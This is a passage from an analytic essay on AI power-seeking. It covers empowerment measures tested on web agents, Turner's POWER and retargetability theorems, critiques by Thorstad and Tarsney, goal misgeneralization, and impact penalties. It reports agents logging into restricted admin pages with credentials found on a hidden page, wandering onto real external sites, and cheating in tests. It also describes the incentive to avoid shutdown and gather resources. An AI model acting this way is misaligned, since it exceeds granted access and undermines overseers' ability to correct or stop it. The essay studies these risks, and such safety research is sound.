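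Song and colleagues then compared the estimates with performance on WebArena, a set of realistic websites for testing agents. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B, all well behind current models. On three of the four sites, the rank correlation between empowerment and discounted reward was between 0.83 and 0.94. On the fourth, an online shop, there was no clear relationship, perhaps because the hard part was reasoning about prices rather than finding the right page. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was a modest 0.39, but simpler measures, such as the variety of pages visited, did no better than 0.16.

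The estimates tracked success less well than they tracked discounted reward, which favours short routes. On the Reddit tasks, o3 succeeded most often, in 17% of attempts, but had the lowest estimate of the three OpenAI models, 0.39 bits. GPT-4o succeeded in 14% and had an estimate of 0.71 bits.

Some of the failures come from the choice of outcome variable. Because the outcome is the entire later state, the measure counts control that no task needs, as with the toggles in the hub. Qwen2.5-32B did badly on the Reddit tasks but had fairly high empowerment, because it left the test site for real external websites in 40% of its attempts. On a customer-service test for a retailer, the smallest models had the highest empowerment because they made up invalid tool calls that produced a variety of error messages. If the outcome were instead the list of verdicts on a set of tasks, neither behavior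 would count unless it affected the verdicts. But the measure would then need the task list that Song and colleagues wanted to avoid.

Their theoretical link between empowerment and reward relies on a similar assumption that rewards are uniformly distributed over states, so a page of error messages is as likely to be valuable as a completed order. They also assume that the agent can reach every state and chooses actions with higher expected rewards more often.

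In a further experiment, the measure detected an instrumental feature. Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from an online shop's administration pages. To do its assigned tasks, the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and enter them, which earned no reward in itself. GPT-4o with a memory of the previous step logged in on 137 of 182 attempts, while GPT-4o-mini never did. Typing valid credentials had an average empowerment of 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones, a negative value that comes from the approximation. Song and colleagues suggest using such jumps to detect agents that gain access to restricted systems. However, a high score would not show whether the access was necessary, as it was here.

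### What carries over to language models

The derivation for goal-reaching assumes a simple form of training that language models only partly share.

| Assumption | Does it hold for language models? |
|---|---|
| The policy receives the goal | Yes, in the prompt |
| Reward depends only on φ | Yes, if φ is the judge's verdict |
| Every goal is equally likely | No |
| Each outcome achieves exactly one goal | No, because instructions overlap |
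| Many goals share a starting state | Often not |
| An attempt either succeeds or fails | For some tasks |

*Thomson* (2026), a report on the continued training of language models, describes a typical mixture. The first stage of reinforcement learning trains single responses to varied queries and general capability tasks, and a later stage covers long tasks that involve planning and tools. Different tasks use different rewards from a library, with separate groups for general queries, research and citations. Such a mixture is far from a uniform prior over outcomes, so a model can earn a high average reward while responding poorly to rare instructions. Where a judge scores quality on a scale, the agent may also always be able to earn more reward, unlike a robot whose block is already in place.

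The difference in starting states affects the mathematics most. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 software projects, each with one bug to fix. An observer can tell from the finished project which instruction the agent had, but the original files would have revealed that anyway. Once the starting state S₀ is known, the goal has no remaining entropy, so

I(G;S | S₀) ≤ H(G | S₀) = 0,

even for an agent that fixes every bug. This training rewards achieving one outcome in each of 1,000 places. It does not reward being able to bring about any of 1,000 outcomes from the same place, which is what empowerment measures. With two equally likely instructions for each project, the goal could carry up to 1 bit.

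Outcomes that receive the same verdicts still earn the same reward, whatever the mixture of tasks. The test for instrumental features also still works, because V(s,g) can be defined as the best expected return under any reward. A login, a functioning tool or a lenient judge is instrumental whenever it raises that return.

These results concern the behaviour that a reward favours, but a language model begins reinforcement learning with habits from earlier training. It might choose an administrator's tool because the code it learned from often uses one. Yang and colleagues found that further training could substantially reduce unnecessary use of powerful tools while preserving general abilities, so the model does not need this habit to complete the tasks.

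## Whether a narrower goal space limits power-seeking

Suppose a designer wants a robot that moves blocks well and seeks little control over anything else. One proposal is to train it only on goals that specify where a block should end up. The reward then depends only on where the block ends up, not on what happens to the lamp, the people in the room or the robot's off switch.

Several theorems show that most reward functions favour keeping options open, which seems to count against this proposal. These theorems concern rewards that can depend on the full state, so the case for narrow goals depends on how much of their result still holds when rewards depend only on φ(s).

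### POWER and the symmetry argument

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their measure is

POWER(s,γ) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[V_R(s,γ) − R(s)],

where R is a reward function drawn from some distribution and V_R is the highest discounted return possible from s under that reward function. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front turns a total into a weighted average per step, so the measure stays finite as γ approaches 1.

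If each reward function is a goal test that gives a reward of 1 in every state where φ(s) = g, POWER measures the share of future time the agent can spend at its goal, while average attainability, A(s), only counts reaching the goal once.

Turner and colleagues illustrate their argument with a small graph. The agent's first move takes it to a shutdown state, a left room or a right room, and it can never come back. Each room has two cells beyond its entrance. In the right room, the agent can stay in either cell. In the left room, it can stay in the lower cell but can only pass through the upper one, so the most it can do there is alternate between the two. If each state's reward is an independent draw from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, POWER has these values as γ approaches 1:

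| Where the agent is | What it can do from there | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Nothing | 0.50 |
| Lower cell of the left room | Stay, or alternate between two cells | 0.58 |
| Lower cell of the right room | Stay in either cell | 0.67 |

These numbers depend on the distribution of rewards. If the distribution rewarded only the shutdown state, that state would have the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore consider every way of permuting the rewards among the states, a set they call the orbit of the reward function.

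For example, suppose the four room cells have rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, and the agent maximizes its long-run average reward. Of the 24 possible orders, 14 make the right room better, 8 make the left room better and 2 produce a tie. The right room offers a copy of everything the left room offers, so whenever the left room is better, swapping the two rooms' rewards makes the right room better. Each order that favours the left is paired this way with a different order that favours the right, so the right room must be better in at least as many orders as the left.

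The same reasoning applies to shutdown, which is one of four states where the agent can stay permanently. If all the rewards differ, shutdown is the best choice in at most a quarter of their permutations. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents maximizing average reward tend to avoid being shut down.

Seeking POWER is still not always optimal. In another of their examples, one move leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3. The move to the higher-POWER state is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because for the rest it is a detour.

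### Permuting states breaks a reward over features

On the robot's table, the goal of having the block in the first place gives a reward of 1 in the 32 states where the block is there and 0 in the other 96. If we swap the rewards of one of those 32 states and one state with the block in the second place, the new reward is 1 in 31 states with the block in the first place and in one state with it in the second. This reward also depends on the lamp, the gripper and the coin, so no function of the block's place alone can express it.

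Almost every permutation has this problem. There are about 1.5 × 10³⁰ ways to choose which 32 of the 128 states have reward 1, and only 4 of them are block goals. A statement about most of the orbit therefore gives no direct information about the four rewards the designer would use.

Restricting the rewards can even reverse the tendency. Suppose a robot can leave a tank of water in a cold room, where it settles at 5°C, or take it to a heated room, where the robot can choose 20°C or 30°C. If any state can have any reward, the heated room is best in two thirds of the permutations. But if the reward is a weight times the temperature, there is only one weight, so there is nothing to permute. A designer who wants cold water will choose a negative weight, which always makes the cold room better even though it offers fewer options.

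Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, gives a condition that restores the result. Let σ be an exchange of outcomes that turns the smaller set of options into part of the larger one. The condition requires an exchange ρ of features such that

φ(σ(s)) = ρ(φ(s)) for every outcome s.

Swapping the outcomes and then computing their features must give the same result as computing the features and then swapping those. If it does, the larger set also contains a copy of the smaller one when both are described by their features. We can then permute the weights on the features instead of the rewards of the states. Turner proves this for rewards that are weighted sums of features. Such rewards cover ordinary goals if each goal has its own feature that equals 1 when a state achieves the goal.

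On the robot's table, swapping the first and second places in all 64 relevant states meets the condition because it turns one block goal into another, but swapping just two states does not. In the tank example, no swap of features can turn 5°C into 20°C.

### Counting goals instead of states

With this condition, we can test the proposal by counting goals. Suppose the robot can let someone shut it down before it has touched anything. The table would then stay as it is, which achieves exactly one goal. The robot has to stay on to achieve any other.

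| What φ keeps | Number of goals | Goals that require staying on | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Block | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Block and lamp | 8 | 7 | 88% |
| Block, lamp and gripper | 64 | 63 | 98% |

With N goals, the robot needs to stay on for a share 1 − 1/N of them. Narrowing the goal space from 64 goals to 4 removes 94% of the goals but lowers this share only from 98% to 75%, so it does little to make shutdown acceptable. Once the block is in place, though, the robot has no reason to resist shutdown unless another goal might follow. The goal prior can matter more than φ. If the block were already in the right place for 97% of the goals, the robot would need to stay on for only 3%.

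Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, give a more general way of counting that does not assume agents act optimally. They call a decision procedure retargetable from outcome A to outcome B if permuting its settings, such as the rewards used in training, can switch its choice from A to B. Suppose each setting that favours A has n permuted versions that favour B, and no two settings share a version. Then, within the orbit of a setting (the set of all its permuted versions), at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A. The permuted versions must also belong to the set of settings under consideration, so restricting that set to certain features can affect whether the theorem applies.

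Suppose that avoiding shutdown takes the robot a little time. The robot then does better by shutting down if its goal is the one already achieved, and by staying on if its goal is any of the other three block goals, so n is 3. If φ keeps only the lamp, n is 1.

### Weights on four kinds of treasure

Turner and Tadepalli apply their theorem to *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and collects items. They first consider rewards that can assign any value to any screen the agent might see after 1,000 steps. Far more of these screens lie outside the first room than inside it. For an agent that maximizes such a reward, n is roughly the number of screens outside the room divided by the number inside, so the great majority of permutations lead the agent out of the room.

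Turner and Tadepalli then restrict the reward to a weighted sum of the keys, swords, torches and amulets that the agent holds at the end, and permute only these four weights. Suppose the training algorithm can explore the first three rooms to the right. An agent that stays in the first room can finish with nothing or with a key. One that leaves can also finish with a sword, or with both. They argue that if all the weights are positive and different, an agent that stays must earn more for a key than for a sword, so swapping these two weights makes it leave the room.

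With only four features, the guarantee falls from an enormous ratio to one permutation in favour of leaving for each one against, but the tendency to leave may be just as strong. If the agent can finish with both items, leaving is best under every positive weighting, with no need to exchange weights. If all four weights are negative, the agent does best with empty hands, however the weights are reordered. The kinds of reward that designers actually use therefore matter more here than the number of features.

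The learning algorithm's ability also matters. Turner and Tadepalli note that DQN, an early deep learning algorithm, never learned to leave the first room, so no choice of weights could redirect it. They expect better algorithms to be easier to redirect and therefore to show stronger power-seeking tendencies. Their analysis of the game is partly informal, and they did not train any agents to test it.

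### What counting can predict

Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that such theorems do not support fears of a catastrophe. He accepts that power would help with many goals, but denies it follows that agents with those goals will pursue power, let alone pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

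This is a good reply to the claim that any intelligent agent will seize power, but it does not support the case for narrow goals. Thorstad leaves the bank alone because he cares about many things besides money. A robot rewarded only for the block's position has no such competing goals unless it acquired them elsewhere. Language models may acquire them from earlier training, but a robot arm trained from scratch does not.

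Thorstad also objects to the method of counting states. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. Either designers can solve the problem by building a Dreamland, or an intelligent agent will regard all of Dreamland's states as much the same. In the second case, Thorstad argues, we cannot conclude much from shutdown being a single state.

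Counting goals avoids this dilemma. The block stays where it is throughout Dreamland, so φ maps the whole network to a single outcome. Entering Dreamland fails three of the four block goals, just as shutdown does. The objection does show that the count depends on which differences matter to the agent, which someone has to specify by choosing φ.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that we cannot predict how an agent will behave from permutations of its values. He values helping an old lady across the road and disvalues robbing her. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of permutations that favour a crime, but does not make him more likely to commit one. The theorems would be informative only if training could easily have produced the permuted values instead.

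For goal-conditioned training, the best answer is that the designer really does draw the goals from a prior. If the prior over block goals is uniform, then in 75% of episodes the robot will receive a goal that requires it to stay on. But this answer covers only the goals in G, and it gives no reason to expect the robot to pursue any others.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Tarsney defends part of the case that artificial agents would seek power, responding to Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* and an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. Gallow found that even randomly chosen desires would bias an agent towards certain choices, such as those that leave less to chance. According to Thorstad, Gallow also argues that disempowering people might close off options, because it leaves fewer agents to interact with.

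Tarsney considers an agent that maximizes expected utility but whose goals are unknown. He assumes that every permutation of its utilities is equally likely, that no utility function is ruled out in advance, and that the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes. A situation gives the agent more power if it allows a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. Tarsney proves that if one situation allows every distribution another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first also extends the range in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and may accept some loss or risk to get it.

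He also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict what such an agent will choose. Applied to the four places for the block, his proof compares two offers:

| Offer | Chance of each place | Utility if three places are good | Utility if one place is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule out one place | 1/3 for each of the others | 1 | 1/3 |
| Favour one place | 1/2 for that place, 1/6 for each of the others | 5/6 | 1/2 |

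An agent that is easy to please takes the first offer because it wants to avoid the bad place, while one that is hard to please takes the second. We cannot tell which offer gives more power without knowing which kind of agent is more common.

The choice of goal family determines which offer ranks higher. The second offer is better for every goal that exactly one place satisfies. Average attainability can therefore rank all states, but only because the designer has already chosen which goals to include.

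Tarsney thinks these gaps matter less for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every goal would favour having such power. Tarsney anticipates the objection that real agents' goals are not random. He does not argue that they are close to random, and he allows that designers might produce agents with no inclination towards power.

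### Narrow goals that need broad means

Tarsney's point about absolute power is also the best argument for narrow goals. If only the block's four places count as outcomes, a robot that can always put the block in any of them already has absolute power over everything its goals distinguish, so taking over the building would not raise its success rate.

More generally, extra control can raise a success rate of p by at most 1 − p. Suppose the robot could take k additional steps to gain control that would make success certain. Its return would change from pγⁿ to γⁿ⁺ᵏ, where n is the number of steps the task takes, so the detour is worthwhile only if γᵏ is greater than p. With p = 0.99 and γ = 0.95, even one extra step is too many. With γ = 0.999, the robot would take up to 10 extra steps to eliminate the last 1% of failures, and with γ = 0.9999 up to 100. Without discounting, a detour of any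 length is worthwhile. If those failures happen because someone takes the block away, the robot would need control over people to prevent them.

The protection against power-seeking comes from the ease of the task, and a narrow goal can be very hard. Turner recalls AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's example of an agent that turns the whole Earth into computers to improve its chance of proving a mathematical conjecture. Its goal is a single yes-or-no feature, narrower than any block goal. Thorstad quotes a similar case from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a system told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives tumours to every living person in order to run medical trials. Both are thought experiments, but neither depends on a large goal space. Broad means are useful because the agent is far from certain to succeed, or because speed matters a great deal.

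Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. Thorstad rightly objects that they offer little argument for going from avoiding shutdown to taking resources. For a narrow goal, this step depends on whether more resources would raise V(s,g), and we can't determine that by counting permutations.

### Learning to pursue the wrong feature

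A designer chooses which features the reward depends on, but the trained network may pursue other features that coincided with them during training. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated it in 2022 with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent earns its reward by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers placed it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before. Varying the coin's position in some of the training levels made this less common.

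Thorstad describes another of the team's experiments, in which an agent learned to open chests with keys. In new levels with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. This case bears more directly on power-seeking because the agent had begun to pursue keys, a means of opening chests, for their own sake. Turner imagines a larger-scale version in which a capable agent comes to value staying alive and gaining resources because both improved its performance in training.

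Training can also fail to teach an agent to protect something it needs. In an experiment by Rohin Shah and colleagues, which Thorstad also describes, an agent trained where trees were plentiful learned to chop them down as fast as it could. In new environments, it caused deforestation.

Thorstad doubts that such failures will grow into catastrophes. He argues that the agents were simple and that more capable systems with broader training should misgeneralize less. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would collect keys and ignore the chests, and it answered that this would be inefficient. The answer shows that GPT-4o understood the task, but it is weak evidence about what a trained agent would do. The agents in Gray Swan's tests presumably also understood their tasks, and some still cheated often.

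Training on many goals makes some of these mistakes less likely. The CoinRun agent could ignore the coin because the coin's position never changed. A robot that receives all four block goals equally often cannot succeed by always going to the same place. But varying the goals does not separate the goal features from other features that always change with them. If every successful attempt ends with the gripper beside the block, the robot might learn to bring its gripper to the specified place, and go there even if the block slips out.

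A narrower φ does not help with this problem and can make it worse. The more features φ drops, the more such mistakes training can leave uncorrected. The designer's φ limits which features can affect the reward, but the network can still learn to pursue features that φ drops.

### General agents need many goals

A robot that can only move a block is of limited use. Turner and Tadepalli point out that a good training method should work for many tasks, and that this flexibility makes the resulting agents retargetable. An assistant that can be given a million different goals needs to stay switched on for nearly all of them. It will also have many more instrumental features than the robot, because each additional goal may need something new.

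Designers could instead train a separate agent for each narrow task. Each would have only the instrumental features of its own task, and losing control of one would matter less. But Turner's thesis describes a future in which thousands of narrow systems, all competing for people's money and attention, become impossible to remove. None of them would need broad goals, because the loss of control would come from their combined effect.

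An agent's power also depends on what it has learned to do. Turner and colleagues give the example of a lottery, where it would be odd to say that a player has the power to win just because some policy would pick the winning ticket. They define a second version of POWER that replaces the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows. By this measure, an agent trained only on block goals has little power over anything else, even if its arm could reach the whole room. This advantage of narrow training shrinks when the agent starts from a general model that already knows how to do other things.

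### Protected features and auxiliary goals

A designer who wants to protect particular features from damage can add them to the goals. The effect on the robot's incentive to stay on depends on which values the goals specify. If every goal specifies a place for the block and the lamp's original setting, there are still four goals, and three require the robot to stay on. If the goals can specify either lamp setting, there are eight, and seven require it. Specifying only the original setting protects the lamp without giving the robot anything new to achieve, although it may still reward undoing changes that people make. In either case, the robot has no reason to avoid damaging a feature that the designer forgot to include.

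Turner's method of attainable utility preservation tries to avoid the need for such a list. The agent earns its usual reward but pays a penalty whenever an action changes its ability to complete a set of auxiliary tasks. With V_i for the best return on auxiliary task i, a simple form of the penalty is

λ × average of |V_i(after the action) − V_i(after doing nothing)|,

where λ determines how much the penalty counts. Because of the absolute value, gaining ability costs as much as losing it. The method therefore discourages an agent from acquiring power as well as from breaking things, whereas Krakovna and colleagues' future-task reward, described earlier, penalizes only losses.

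Suppose the robot could unlock a rail that lets its arm reach a second table. Unlocking the rail would raise the robot's success rate on the block from 99% to 100% and also let it move everything on the second table. Let λ be 0.1 and ignore discounting.

| Auxiliary tasks | Gain in reward | Penalty | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| All concern its own block | 0.01 | 0.001 | Unlocks the rail |
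| Half concern objects on the second table | 0.01 | About 0.05 | Leaves it locked |

The action and the power gained are the same in both rows. The penalty reflects that power only if it would be useful for some auxiliary task.

Turner found that even randomly generated auxiliary rewards, which contained no information about the correct objective, produced cautious behaviour in small grid worlds. He also reports success in larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that change according to simple rules. Random rewards remove the need to know what people value, but they must still be computed from some input. If that input is a camera image that leaves out the second table, the robot can unlock the rail with almost no penalty.

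Choosing λ is more difficult when the task is harder. An agent that needs a laboratory to find a cure would gain the ability to do many other things there, and the penalty would include all of them. A high λ would make the agent avoid the laboratory and fail at its task, while a low λ would let it use the laboratory and any other source of power whose benefit to the task exceeded the penalty.
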